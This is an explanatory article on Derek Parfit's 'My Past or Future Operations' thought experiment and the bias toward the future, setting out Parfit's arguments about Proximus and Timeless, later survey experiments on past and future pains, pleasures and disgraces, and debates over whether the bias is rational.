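# Parfit's "My Past or Future Operations" and the bias toward the future

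## What is the case of the past or future operations, and what was it meant to show?

"My Past or Future Operations" is a thought experiment in the philosophy of rationality. A hospital patient hopes that he suffered ten hours of surgery yesterday, because the alternative is one hour of surgery later today. Philosophers use the case to ask whether it can be rational to care about when a pain happens, apart from how bad it is. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) published it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He had read the cases and much of the surrounding argument to the Aristotelian Society in London in November 1983, under the title *Rationality and Time*.

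The patient is in hospital for surgery that is completely safe and always works, but is agonizing. He can't have an anaesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon. He has had the operation once before and remembers how much it hurt. The hospital now gives patients a drug afterwards that removes their memories of the last few hours. He wakes up with no memory of having gone to sleep, and asks his nurse when his operation will be and how long it must take. She can't remember which of two patients he is. One had his operation yesterday, and it lasted ten hours, the longest on record. The other will have a one-hour operation later today. She goes to find out.

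While the nurse is away, the patient hopes to learn that he is the one who suffered for ten hours yesterday. Parfit expected most readers to share this hope, which later researchers tested with surveys. He took it to be so strong that anyone who could make it true would do so. A religious patient might pray for it, believing that God foresaw the prayer and arranged yesterday's events accordingly.

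### Why the patient forgets

The amnesia can look like a trick, but Parfit put it there to make the comparison even. Someone who learns that he has an hour of surgery coming has a belief about pain and a rough ability to imagine it. He has nothing like a memory of it. If the other patient could remember yesterday's ordeal, the two men would differ in a further way, and an untidy one, since some memories of pain are themselves painful and others aren't. Without the memory, each man has only a bare belief that he did or will suffer, plus the power to imagine how awful it was or will be. What separates them is the tense of the belief and the number of hours. (Not everyone agrees that this is fair, since the man with surgery ahead can still dread it.)

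Does forgetting make the pain matter less? Some writers hold that a person can rationally ignore a stretch of his future if no memories link it to the rest of his life. That would take amnesia twice over, with no memories during the ordeal and none of it later, and Parfit's patient has all his memories while the surgeon is at work. Nor can forgetting afterwards be enough by itself. A man who already knows that he is about to die, and who then learns that his death will be painful, has reason to mind, though he will never remember the pain. (The book lost a "not" from the sentence that makes this point, so that it reads backwards. The 1983 paper has it right.)

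Parfit offers a second version, which he credits to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, for readers who still distrust the drug. The patient wakes up and remembers suffering for a long time yesterday, but not how long. Either he had five hours of pain and his treatment is over, or he had two hours and has one more to come. Parfit would again prefer the first. He would accept a life with more pain, five hours rather than three, provided that none of it is still ahead.

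### The biases, and the people who reject them

Both cases involve the bias toward the future, or future bias, which is the preference, other things equal, for bad events to be past rather than future and good events to be future rather than past. A related and more familiar attitude is the bias toward the near, or near bias, which is caring more about the nearer future than the further future merely because it is nearer. Temporal neutrality opposes both biases, holding that the timing of a good or harm within a life has no importance in itself.

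Future bias is easily confused with a preference for having pain early. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, separates the two by varying when the patient is asked whether he would prefer a ten-hour operation on the earlier day or a one-hour operation on the later day. He chooses the shorter operation if asked before he enters the hospital, or as he leaves, when both days are past. He prefers the longer one only if asked between the two, when it would be over and the shorter one would still be ahead, so his preference depends on where the present falls relative to the operations.

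The "merely" in the definition of near bias also matters. Preferring a sure pleasure now to a doubtful one next year is a response to doubt, and neutralists don't object to it. Podgorski (2025) says in *Rationality and Time Bias* that wanting one's life to improve over time isn't a time bias in the relevant sense either, because this preference concerns the shape of the whole life and doesn't favor any time as such.

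The two biases often have opposite effects, which makes near bias hard to spot. Near bias inclines people to postpone pains, while future bias inclines them to get pains over with. Parfit imagines a patient who can have a painful treatment now or wait a year for new equipment that will make it half as painful. If the patient cares half as much about anything a year away, the later treatment should matter to him only a quarter as much as the present one. He may still choose to have it now, at double the pain, because waiting would mean a year of dread. With pleasures, near bias favors having them sooner and future bias favors postponing them. On his tenth birthday, Parfit resolved that he would always eat the marzipan on his cake last.

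The neutralists Parfit had in mind included Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls. Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (quoted by Brink) that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." Rawls agreed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that whether something comes earlier or later is no rational ground for caring about it more or less. Both accepted that greater certainty about the near future, or changes in a person's capacity for enjoyment, could justify treating times differently. Rawls spent much of his career opposing utilitarians, and Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, calls this a rare point of agreement between him and them. Sidgwick also thought the principle was common sense. Scheffler thinks Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong about that, since most people have firm preferences that conflict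 with the principle, and counts this among the lessons of Parfit's discussion.

Sidgwick and Rawls were thinking of ordinary imprudence, in which someone prefers a smaller good now to a greater good later. But they stated the principle for any difference between earlier and later, so it also covers the difference between yesterday and today.

### The quarrel with the Self-interest Theory

Parfit was arguing against the Self-interest Theory, the view that each person has most reason to do what would be best for himself over his whole life. People who hold it regard near bias as plainly irrational. Parfit challenged them on this point because he thought their position was strongest there.

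Parfit gives them an opponent called Proximus, an imaginary man who cares more about his nearer future simply because it is nearer. Proximus knows all the facts, thinks clearly, and does not regret this preference. He often chooses a much worse pain later over a mild pain soon. For example, he might swap an hour of pain today for ten hours next year.

The natural objection to Proximus is that he chooses the pain he knows to be worse. He can reply that he would choose the milder pain if badness were the only difference, but one pain is also further off, and he takes account of both facts. So the Self-interest Theorist has to show that distance in time shouldn't count. The best argument is that a distant pain will hurt just as much when it comes. Parfit calls this argument excellent but points out that a Self-interest Theorist can't use it, because other people's pains also hurt just as much,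 and Self-interest Theorists think it perfectly rational to care more about one's own.

One could reply, correctly, that someone else's pain doesn't hurt me, while my pain next year will. This shows that who feels a pain and when they feel it are different questions, but not that only who feels it can matter.

Brink thinks there is a better reply. A person who gives up something now for a greater good later is compensated, because the same person makes the sacrifice and gets the benefit. A person who makes a sacrifice for a stranger gets nothing back unless the stranger returns the favor. That is a reason to treat "Who?" and "When?" differently, and it counts against Proximus, who leaves his later self worse off for the sake of his present comfort. It has less force against the man in the hospital bed, because he is only hoping, not making a trade. The fact that people can be compensated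 over time doesn't obviously settle which news he should hope for.

Without an argument of this kind, the Self-interest Theorist can still claim it is obvious that it matters who suffers and doesn't matter when. Parfit designed the operations case to test this claim. The patient himself is the one who suffers either way, so if only the amount of pain mattered, he ought to prefer the single hour still to come. Only timing could justify preferring the ten hours already past. Yet Parfit says most people would deny that this preference is irrational. If they are right, it isn't obvious that timing can't matter, and the Self-interest Theorist can no longer dismiss Proximus by saying that it is. He has to explain why Proximus's bias toward the near is irrational if the bias toward the future is not.

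This removes one reason for calling Proximus irrational, but it falls well short of proving that he is rational. Parfit adds that even if Proximus is irrational, that doesn't show the Self-interest Theory is correct. Supporters of a rival theory that starts from what a person wants now could also call him irrational, since their theory could include a rational requirement to care equally about all of one's future.

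Three positions remain for anyone who accepts the parallel:

- Neutrality: both biases are irrational. The patient should hope for the one hour, and shouldn't be relieved to learn that he had the ten.
- The hybrid view: near bias is irrational, but future bias is permitted or even required. Its defenders have to find some difference between the past and the further future that makes timing count in one case and not in the other.
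- Permitting both: neither the patient nor Proximus is making a mistake.

(One could also excuse Proximus and condemn the patient, but that would not help a Self-interest Theorist.) Greene and Sullivan (2015) report in *Against Time Bias* that the hybrid view is the usual one among philosophers. They find it untenable and recommend that anyone who rejects near bias also become neutral about the past. Which of the three views is right depends heavily on whether future bias is defensible, which is hard to judge without some idea of what a person who lacks it would be like.

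### Timeless

Parfit imagines a man called Timeless, who has no bias toward the future. When Timeless is told that he once had a month of agony, he is as distressed as if he had just learned that a month of agony was coming. When he is reminded of a past period of great enjoyment, he is as pleased as if it lay ahead.

A Self-interest Theorist might claim that nobody could be like Timeless and lack future bias. An attitude that nobody could lack can't be irrational, so only near bias, which some people clearly do lack, would be left to criticize. One ground for the claim is that wanting seems to point forward in time. Parfit answers with a story in which he hears that an old friend, from whom he parted in anger, is dying in a distant country, and he writes to ask her forgiveness. A week later he doesn't know whether she is still alive. He most wants the letter to reach her before she dies,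 and he doesn't care whether both events are already in the past. Dread may have no exact backward-looking equivalent, but a thought about past agony could still be just as distressing as one about future agony, which is all that Timeless's attitude requires.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Timeless then goes into hospital himself. This time the operation takes ten hours whichever patient he is, and he doesn't know whether it happened yesterday or will happen later today. The nurse tells him it was yesterday, which she thinks is good news. Timeless is just as glum as before, because the ordeal is as long, as painful and as much a part of his life as it would have been this afternoon. In another version, without the amnesia, visitors see him the day before the operation and the day after, and find him equally miserable both times.

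Most people would say that he is making a mistake. Podgorski would likewise find it bizarre if a patient shrugged on hearing that her operation was still to come, and he suggests that common sense treats future bias as required, not merely allowed. But it is hard to say what the mistake is. Replying "If it were in your future, you would still have to go through it" doesn't explain it, because "still" only repeats that the pain would be in the future.

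So far Timeless just seems unlucky in his temperament. Parfit argues that, on the contrary, we would be better off like him. Timeless does lose the relief that other people feel when something bad is over. But he is also spared their sadness when something good is over, and Parfit thinks the gains are larger. One reason has to do with memory. A person who thinks only about the nice parts of his future will walk into avoidable trouble. A person who thinks mostly about the nice parts of his past runs much less risk, as long as he keeps the bad memories that teach him something. So someone who got equal pleasure from both directions could spend his time looking back at the best of it. (This does depend on his managing to forget. An old agony that somebody brings up at dinner would hurt Timeless as if he had it coming.)

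The larger gain is in how he would feel about ageing and death. Epicurus argued that nobody regrets not having existed before birth, so nobody should regret not existing after death. His Roman follower Lucretius called the time before birth a mirror image of the time after death. Parfit thinks the argument fails because of future bias. People who have the bias can be calm about a past pain that really was bad, so their calm about past non-existence doesn't show that it was nothing to regret. Brink notes that a neutralist can also use the symmetry to reach the opposite conclusion. If death is bad because it deprives people of good life, then starting life late was bad for the same reason, and they should regret both. Parfit says that he would far prefer to have been around since 1700, with Hume and Byron among his friends. He still finds some consolation in the failed argument. People dread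 only future non-existence, and by thinking often about their past non-existence, which they view serenely, they might come to view death with a little of the same serenity.

Parfit argues that Timeless, who lacks the bias toward the future, would hardly need consolation about death. He imagines people without this bias who, like Adam, begin life as adults with adult knowledge. On their first day they have nothing to look back on, but this wouldn't trouble them much, since they have their whole lives to look forward to. On their last day they have nothing to look forward to, but they have their whole lives to look back on. If the first day was no cause for dread, it is hard to see why the last should be. One might object that the dead can't enjoy looking back. Parfit replies that people who don't yet exist can't enjoy looking forward, and nobody on the first day would have minded that.

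Parfit himself says this reasoning has a limit. It suits passive people, who take life's pleasures as they come, but not those whose joy in the future comes from making plans, because nobody can plan the past. For many readers that will be a large exception. Still, they needn't be wholly passive to see some benefit in being able, at seventy, to enjoy past pleasures instead of only missing them.

Parfit concludes that future bias is bad for us and that, if we could, we ought not to have it. By "ought" he means only that it would be better if everyone were happier. Whether the bias is irrational is a separate question, and he uses grief to illustrate the difference. Someone who has lost the person he loved most should perhaps try, after a time, to grieve less, but his grief isn't irrational just because it makes him unhappy. When told that sorrow was fruitless, Hume answered, "Very true, and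 for that very reason I am sorry." The distinction also rules out an easy defense of the hybrid view, which is to say that near bias harms people while future bias is harmless. Parfit thinks both do harm on the whole, and that the harm wouldn't settle whether either is rational anyway.

People report Parfit's position in opposite ways. Brink writes of Parfit's "defense" of the bias. *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler's stance on time neutrality* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post about a book of Scheffler's, presents Parfit as the defender of neutrality whom Scheffler sets out to refute, and the abstract of a St Andrews thesis, *No tears for spilt milk*, lists him with Sidgwick and Rawls among the sources of the neutral view. Sentences in Parfit can support either report. He has the preference himself and says most people will find it hard to believe it irrational, but he also says we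 would be better off without it. Moller (2002), in *Parfit on Pains, Pleasures, and the Time of their Occurrence*, is more careful. He treats the case as a problem for the Self-interest Theorist and doubts that Parfit could endorse the argument that future bias is irrational. Parfit's own conclusions are conditional. They concern what a Self-interest Theorist can consistently hold, and they depend on whether time really passes. Both of the views he leaves open to such a theorist include something he expects readers to find hard to believe.

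## Who has this preference, and about which events?

Parfit based his claim that "most of us" would hope for the ten hours on his own reaction and a guess about his readers. Researchers have since presented his case, or a similar one, to several thousand people. Most share the hope when they hear Parfit's own story, but fairly small changes to it can lead most people to the opposite preference.

### Parfit's story and simpler versions of it

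Weijers (2019) reported the test closest to Parfit's wording in a talk, *What's Going On with Parfit's Surgery Cases?* Of 91 undergraduates given a shortened version of the case, 71% preferred to have had the ten-hour operation yesterday rather than have the one-hour operation still to come. The share was the same among 63 others who were told that the one-hour operation would start in ten minutes. Parfit's second version offers either five hours yesterday or two yesterday and one still to come, and 84% of 67 people preferred the five hours.

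Weijers accepts that Parfit predicted these answers correctly but doubts his explanation of them. Weijers suspects that the drug makes yesterday's pain seem as if it never happened, while the pain to come will still be felt. In the second version, the lighter option also involves two separate bouts of pain, and people may dislike having two bouts and pay little attention to the number of hours. To check, Weijers wrote simpler versions with a single bout in each option. Offered ten hours of pain yesterday or one hour today, with everything later forgotten, only 28% of 79 people chose the ten hours. With five hours in place of ten, 25% of 63 people and 28% of 87 chose the five hours.

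Neither suspicion explains the fall from 71% to 28%, because the stripped-down version keeps the forgetting and Parfit's first case already had one bout on each side. The slides list one of the five-hour versions with forgetting in one table and without it in another, which makes the results harder to interpret. My Past or Future Operations asks readers to imagine themselves in bed, waiting for the nurse, whereas a bare pair of options may lead them to compare two amounts of pain from outside.

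Another conflict in the results supports the same conclusion. Lee, Hoerl and colleagues (2020), in *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future*, asked adults and children which of two characters they would rather be. When both characters had the same amount of pain, people preferred the one whose pain was over. When the choice was between two past pains and one future pain, about half the adults switched to the character with the future pain. The survey article *Bias Towards the Future* suggests that asking people who they would rather be makes them judge whole lives, and that almost anyone doing this will pick the life with less pain.

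### Ten bad meals or one

The largest group of experiments replaces surgery with food. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future*, asked Americans recruited online to imagine being an astronaut five years into a ten-year voyage. The ship serves bland meals except on one day, when it serves the astronaut's favorite meal or, in another version, the meal they dislike most. The astronaut wakes from a dream about the meal and can't remember whether they have eaten it yet. Most people wanted the good meal to be tomorrow and the bad one to have been yesterday.

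If the past and future amounts are equal, this preference could be only a tiebreaker. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021), in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, therefore made the past amount ten times larger, as Parfit had. They also asked some people about another astronaut, Freddie, instead of themselves.

| Ten meals in the past, or one tomorrow | People | Preferred ten past | Preferred one future | Neither |
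|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own most disliked meal | 88 | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Freddie's most disliked meal | 70 | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Own favorite meal | 70 | 65.7% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| Freddie's favorite meal | 74 | 64.9% | 16.2% | 18.9% |

The first row supports Parfit. A clear majority would rather have more of something bad, so long as it is over. The third row shows a limit that he didn't discuss, since only about one person in eight would give up ten past treats for one still to come. Philosophers who defend future bias nearly always use examples about pain, and these figures suggest why. (There are reasons for caution. A nasty dinner is a long way from surgery without anaesthetic, and the researchers had to drop 220 of their 522 recruits for skipping questions or failing an attention check.)

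Even the result for equal amounts depends on how researchers ask the question. In the studies above, people agreed or disagreed with a statement such as "I would prefer to learn" that the meal came yesterday. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Why are people so darn past biased?*, used the same astronaut but gave people a slider that ran from yesterday to tomorrow, and most wanted the disliked meal to be tomorrow. *Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* (2021) found that average answers leaned the same way among people judging bad events in Freddie's life. The proposed explanation is that moving a slider feels like choosing when the event happens, and a future event might still turn out less bad. If so, these people weren't comparing equal harms. But the result is still a problem for anyone who thinks the preference is a fixed fact about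 human nature.

### Memory and dread

In *Past-future preferences for hedonic goods and the utility of experiential memories*, Lee, Shardlow and colleagues (2022) tested how much the forgetting in Parfit's case matters. They described an invented illness that wipes out a week of memory. The patient either had ten painful treatments during the lost week or will have one next week, and a nurse has gone to find out which. In the first study, 82% of 45 adults hoped for the ten past treatments. In the second, 78% of 40 adults did so when told the memories would never return, but only 50% of 36 did when told the memories were about to come back.

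Most people who switched to the single future treatment said that going through one treatment was better than having to remember ten. So forgetting does matter, as Weijers suspected. But these answers don't show that people care about past pain for its own sake. People would have these unpleasant memories in the future, so someone who cared only about the future would count them too.

(Children answered differently. With permanent forgetting, only 27% of 48 seven- and eight-year-olds hoped for the ten treatments in the first study, and ten- and eleven-year-olds split about evenly. In the 2020 experiments, children of seven already wanted equal pains to be past, so the younger ones may just have been counting treatments.)

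Brink objects that Parfit's comparison is unfair because the drug removes the memory of pain but not the anticipation of it. A man who may have surgery this afternoon can dread it, which is itself unpleasant, while a man who had surgery yesterday is spared the unpleasantness of remembering it. A fair comparison would keep both memory and anticipation or remove both.

Lee and colleagues roughly kept both anticipation and memory when they let the memories return, and most people no longer preferred past pain. Removing both is harder, because it is difficult to stop people who have just read about an operation from thinking about it. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* describes an attempt with foul-tasting medicine. Some people read that the hospital's computers had crashed and that they wouldn't learn about any remaining dose until the following week. The paper concludes that the difference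 between anticipating and remembering explains, at most, some people's preferences some of the time. Its evidence on memory was also weaker than Lee's. In one experiment, 60% preferred ten past doses when they would never remember them, and 54% did when they would. In another, the figures were 57% and 45%.

Parfit's numbers also limit how much Brink's complaint can explain. A temporally neutral patient would hope for the ten hours only if a few hours of dread were as bad as nine hours of surgery without anaesthetic. Dread may well make the majority larger, but it is hard to believe that it accounts for all of it.

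Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, measured how bad people think the memories are by making both options past or both future. A patient has had, or will have, either one hour of agonizing treatment that he will remember or ten hours that he will never remember. When the treatment was still to come, 14% of 79 people hoped for the ten forgotten hours, compared with 41% of 81 when it was over. A second experiment dealt only with the past and let people say that they had no preference. Of 89 people, 47% hoped for the remembered hour, 33% hoped for the ten forgotten hours, and 20% had no preference.

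So for about a third of these people, the memory of one hour's agony was worse than nine extra hours of agony already over. Removing the memory takes away something many people care a lot about, which gives Brink's complaint some force. The difference between 14% and 41% also suggests that people care less about the pain itself once it is past, although dread could again explain part of the difference. Of the 29 people who chose the ten forgotten hours in the second experiment, ten said their main reason was that pain they can't remember in some sense didn't happen to them. This is very close to what Weijers suspected about Parfit's drug, but only about one in nine of all the participants gave this reason.

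### Does past pain count for nothing?

The philosopher Meghan Sullivan wrote in *Time Biases* (2018) that "we assign no value" to a merely past pain or pleasure. To someone with this absolute future bias, no amount of past pain could be worse news than a minute of future pain. A partial bias gives past pain some weight, but less than future pain.

Parfit's case can't tell these apart. Suppose that a patient gives an hour of past pain some fraction *w* of the weight of an hour of future pain, and that hours simply add up. He will hope for the ten hours whenever 10*w* is less than 1, so any weight below a tenth will do. In the second version he compares 5*w* with 2*w* + 1, and he will prefer the five hours at any weight below a third. If people's bias is partial and varies in strength, more of them should choose the past pain in the second version than in the first. They did, by 84% to 71%,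 and this needs no special dislike of separate bouts. (It doesn't explain the low figures for Weijers's stripped-down versions.)

For pleasures, the evidence against absolute bias is strong. Most people preferred ten past favorite meals to one in the future, so they must have given past pleasures some weight. In a follow-up, *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?* (2022), Greene, Latham and colleagues found that most people preferred one future pleasure to two past ones. On the same simple arithmetic, a typical person gives past pleasures between a tenth and a half of the weight of future ones.

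For pain, the best evidence comes from Shardlow and colleagues, who asked the people who chose ten forgotten hours over one remembered hour how long the forgotten treatment would have to be before they changed their minds. About 60% had switched by 25 hours. About a quarter, or about 8% of everyone in the experiment, said they would never switch, even at 100 hours. This doesn't directly measure how many people are absolutely biased, because both options were in the past. Still, most people seem to have a partial bias, often strong enough for Parfit's ten-to-one case, and absolute bias looks rare.

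### Disgrace and other harms that nobody feels

The preference seems to weaken or vanish when the bad event isn't a pain. Brink is drawn to the preference in Parfit's case when he thinks about pain, but he would rather have a small disgrace in his future than a large one in his past. Disgrace is a non-hedonic harm, meaning that what makes it bad is not how it feels, and its date doesn't seem to matter to him. Parfit had made a similar exception for events that give people pride or shame.

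Caspar Hare's *Time—The Emotional Asymmetry* (2013) gives an example with equal harms. Hare imagines learning that his wife plans to be unfaithful to him this week. He goes to Yorkshire to work on philosophy, and as the days pass he doesn't know whether she has done so yet. He finds he has no preference about whether it has already happened.

If future bias covers pains and pleasures but not disgraces and betrayals, neutralists can ask why an event's date should matter only in the first case. Brink takes the restriction as a sign that the bias is arbitrary. But ordinary people's preferences don't follow this division so neatly. *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* tested 813 people, and some of them read about an astronaut on a one-way trip with no contact with Earth. During the voyage, the mayor of the astronaut's home town will award the astronaut a prize, or somebody will release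 embarrassing photographs. The lack of contact was meant to avoid a problem with Hare's story, where a husband might want the affair to be in the future so that he could still prevent it.

About half of the people asked wanted the photographs to be out already. Most people did not want the prize to be in the future, and many of them preferred that the mayor had already awarded it. Fewer than a quarter of the people asked about prizes and photographs had no preference. On a seven-point scale where 4 is the middle and higher numbers mean more future bias, people averaged 5.76 for their own meals and 4.15 for their own prizes and photographs.

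The bias is therefore much weaker for these events, but people don't generally agree with Hare that the timing is a matter of indifference. Brink's example survives better, because he compares a large disgrace with a small one and the experiment compared equal embarrassments. Someone could want the photographs to be out already and still prefer a minor scandal next year to a ruinous one last year. (One would also have to imagine that the ruinous scandal has no lasting consequences. Otherwise Brink might be worrying about his future after all.)

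### Other people's pain

Parfit noticed another limit to this preference, which concerns other people's pain. In My Past Ordeals, he considers his own past agonies and finds that he views them with indifference. He then imagines that he is an exile whose widowed mother is fatally ill in the country he left. He is deeply distressed to hear that she will suffer terribly for months before she dies. The next day he hears that she has already been through those months of suffering and is dead. He says that this news wouldn't greatly relieve him, though it should if he felt about her pain as he feels about his own.

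The case isn't perfectly clean. If her suffering is past, she has also died sooner, and *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* points out that this gives even a neutralist a reason to prefer that it were still to come. In another version the suffering is over but she is alive, and Parfit would be less distressed. If she is like him, she now views her ordeal with indifference, and her attitude affects his. He thinks that concern for another person's past pain shows itself most purely when that person is dead. (He also uses these cases in an argument about time's passage, which is a separate matter.)

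An early experiment seemed to confirm that people are biased only about their own experiences. In *A Wrinkle in Time*, the psychologists Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008) asked people what payment would be fair for some boring data entry. People wanted 60% more for work they had yet to do than for work they had already done, but recommended the same payment for a stranger whether the work was past or future.

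The case of Freddie the astronaut doesn't fit this pattern. As the table shows, 77% of people preferred that he had already eaten ten disgusting meals. That share was higher than for their own meals, but the difference was not statistically reliable. With equal amounts, the bias was weaker for Freddie than for oneself, but a majority still had it. The researchers suggest that people imagine themselves in Freddie's place and report what they would want there. People can't easily do this for a stranger they know nothing about. Parfit's remark about his living mother fits this explanation well. One can no longer argue that future bias is arbitrary simply on the ground that people have it only for themselves.

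Weijers's results conflict with this. Of 74 people asked about their own mother, 81% preferred that she had suffered for five hours yesterday rather than two hours yesterday and one today. But when the choice was between ten hours yesterday and one hour today, only 9% of 100 people preferred the ten hours. Weijers attributes the difference to the second bout of pain in the first question's lighter option, though the number of hours yesterday also changed.

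### A daughter near or far

Hare (2008), in *A Puzzle About Other-Directed Time-Bias*, suggests that whether we have this preference on another person's behalf depends on our distance from them. Suppose your daughter is on the other side of the world and you can't contact her. She has either a very painful operation on 27 July or a fairly painful one on 29 July, and either would be completely successful. It is now the 28th. Hare expects most parents to hope for the milder operation, though it is still to come. Now suppose you reach her bedside on the 28th and find her asleep. Hare expects most parents to hope that she has already had the more painful one. They think about her life as a whole until they are at her bedside, when they think about her predicament.

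Both reactions seem natural, but they don't fit together. There are four possible outcomes:

- A: you are near her, and the worse operation is over.
- B: you are far away, and the worse operation is over.
- C: you are near her, and the milder operation is still to come.
- D: you are far away, and the milder operation is still to come.

You prefer A to C because, when you are at her bedside, you want her pain to be in the past. You prefer C to D because, if her operation is still to come, you want to be there to comfort her. You prefer D to B because, when you are far away, you want her to have the milder operation. And you prefer B to A because, if the operation is over and she is recovering well, you would rather be at home. This last preference is the least obvious, but a modest reason for being elsewhere, such as work or the cost of the trip, is enough to justify it.

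These preferences are circular. You prefer A to C, C to D, D to B, and B to A, so you can't rank the outcomes from best to worst. Whichever one turns out to be true, you would rather have had another.

One person could hold all four preferences at once, even if a parent ordinarily has the first only when near and the third only when far. A jet-lagged parent who wakes in the dark on the 28th, unsure whether he has made the trip yet, can compare all four outcomes. If he thinks that distance should affect what he hopes for his daughter, his preferences will be circular.

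To make his preferences consistent, he has to give up at least one of them. Wanting to be with her before an operation, and at home once it is over, has nothing to do with future bias, and neither wish seems mistaken. That leaves his preferences about her pain. If he is biased toward the future on her behalf wherever he is, he will prefer B to D, and he can consistently rank the outcomes B, A, C, D. If he is neutral wherever he is, he will prefer C to A, and he can consistently rank them C, D, B, A. The inconsistency arises only because he is biased at the bedside and neutral at a distance, so the argument is an objection to selective bias, not to future bias as such. It doesn't apply to the patient who hopes he has already had his ten-hour operation, or to a person who is biased about his own pain and always neutral about everyone else's.

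By Weijers's account, Hare thinks that the parent should think about her predicament in both places. Distance made little difference in the experiments, though, so few people may need this advice. When Weijers asked about someone far away, 12% of 50 people preferred the ten hours of pain to the one, close to the 9% for a mother nearby. The wording differed a little, with ten hours today against one tomorrow. Most people also wanted Freddie's bad meals to be over, even though he was halfway between two planets.

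## Does anything about the past justify caring less about it?

Most people share the patient's hope, but that preference could still be a mistake. Anyone who defends it should be able to say why past pain matters less. The usual answers are that nobody can change the past and that the passage of time moves people away from it.

### Nobody can change the past

One defense of the bias toward the future is that worrying can help a person avoid pain only if the pain is still to come. Parfit tests this defense by imagining a prisoner whose captors will torture him later today, whatever he does. The prisoner has no more control over this pain than over last week's, yet he doesn't think of it as already over, and he will be greatly relieved when it is. Control doesn't seem to matter with pleasures either. Podgorski points out that it isn't generally reasonable to prefer a pleasure one controls to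 an identical pleasure one doesn't.

One could answer that future bias is a useful general habit, even if it doesn't help in every case. People can usually affect the future but never the past, and someone who brooded equally over both would be worse at avoiding future pain. Parfit replies that the same reasoning excuses near bias. People have less time to do anything about tomorrow's pain than about next year's, so a habit of attending to the near future is useful too, even if it doesn't help when the near pain is inevitable. A defender of the hybrid view therefore can't accept this excuse for future bias but not for near bias.

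In *Future bias in action*, Latham, Miller and colleagues (2021) tested what happens to the bias when people can affect their past. They recruited 1,462 Americans online but analyzed only 743, excluding the rest mostly for failing a comprehension question. Participants imagined that aliens had kidnapped them and given them thousands of electric shocks, too many to count. Before letting them go, the aliens offer one more shock. One of the aliens will then travel back a week and report the choice, so those who accept will turn out to have already had 10,000 shocks, and those who refuse 10,100. Accepting one shock therefore prevents a hundred past ones. Other participants had no choice, and read that the aliens had randomly put them on one of two schedules with the same numbers of shocks as the two options.

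| Question | 100 extra past shocks | One future shock | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control: which would you hope for? | 69.0% | 26.0% | 5.0% |
| No control: which is better? | 66.3% | 28.6% | 5.1% |
| Control: which would you choose? | 60.0% | 36.7% | 3.3% |
| Control: which is the better choice? | 40.2% | 53.3% | 6.5% |

Further groups read versions in which the total number of shocks was the same either way. Over all the versions, average future bias, on the same kind of seven-point scale as in the meal experiments, was 5.07 without control and 4.25 with it. So part of the preference does seem to depend on the belief that the past is out of reach. (Choosing may also have led people to add up the shocks.)

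*Future bias in action* suggests that this makes the bias at least partly rational, since people care more about the past when they have a practical reason to. But a preference can respond to something that isn't a good reason for it. Like Parfit's prisoner, the people without control couldn't affect the future shock any more than the past ones, and two thirds of them still preferred a hundred extra shocks in the past. "Accept what you can't change" is sensible advice about what to pay attention to, but it applies as much to an inevitable shock this afternoon as to yesterday's shocks, so it can't be a reason to treat them differently.

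The same experiment bears on the evolutionary explanation of the bias. An animal that cares about future pain can sometimes avoid it, while caring about past pain brings no such benefit, so natural selection could have produced creatures that care only about future pain. One version of this explanation treats the bias as wired in, like the human distaste for grass, which doesn't depend on believing that grass has little food value. If future bias worked like this, giving people power over their past should not have changed their answers. It changed them somewhat, so this version is at most part of the explanation.

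Parfit says that even if evolution produced the bias, this by itself doesn't show whether the bias is justified. It does weaken the argument that there is probably something right about the bias because nearly everyone has it. Brink uses evolution only to explain why people might keep a preference that he doubts on other grounds. Parfit thought a neutralist could also point out that people are much less biased about the pains of others, where their own survival isn't at stake. The surveys have weakened this point since 1984, because most respondents also wanted Freddie the astronaut's bad meals to be over. Evolution would explain near bias equally well, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to excuse only one of the two biases.

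### The passage of time

In 1959 the logician Arthur Prior drew attention to the relief people express when they say "Thank goodness that's over." Suppose a man knows on Thursday that his dental treatment will end at noon on Friday. He isn't relieved until Friday afternoon, apparently because the treatment is then past, which no list of dates and times would tell him. Prior concluded that being past, present or future is a real feature of events. *Future bias in action* notes that his argument has had many critics. One difficulty is that a lost walker may know exactly where the campsite is on the map, but be relieved only when he finds out that it is *here*. Nobody infers from this that being here is a real feature of places. His relief depends on a thought about where he is, and the dental patient's may likewise depend only on a thought about when he is.

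Even if time really passes, it is hard to say why this should make past pain matter less. Parfit asks what it means to say that a future pain gets closer while a past one recedes, beyond the fact that, at later times, the future pain will be closer to what is then the present. At earlier times, the past pain was closer to what was then the present. Karhu (2022) reports in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?* that Caspar Hare considered several theories about how the past differs from the future and found none that would justify the bias. One of these theories, that the future is still unsettled, would instead be a reason to want bad things in the future, where they might not happen.

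Podgorski makes the same complaint about the main theories on which time passes:

- Presentism holds that only the present exists. Past and future pains are then equally unreal.
- On the moving spotlight theory all times exist, and the present is special. Past and future pains equally lack what makes it special.
- On the growing block theory the past and present exist but the future doesn't yet. If anything, past pains should then matter more.
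- On the shrinking block theory the present and future exist and the past has gone. This would suit future bias, but almost nobody believes it.

Someone who believes that time passes can still say that future pains matter because they will be present one day, and past pains won't be. Karhu asks what "it will be present" adds to "it is in the future." Defenders therefore tend to say that no explanation is needed, because it is a basic truth that suffering doesn't matter once it is over. Parfit takes this view seriously and allows that Timeless, who isn't relieved to hear that his ordeal is past, may be making a mistake too gross for argument to correct.

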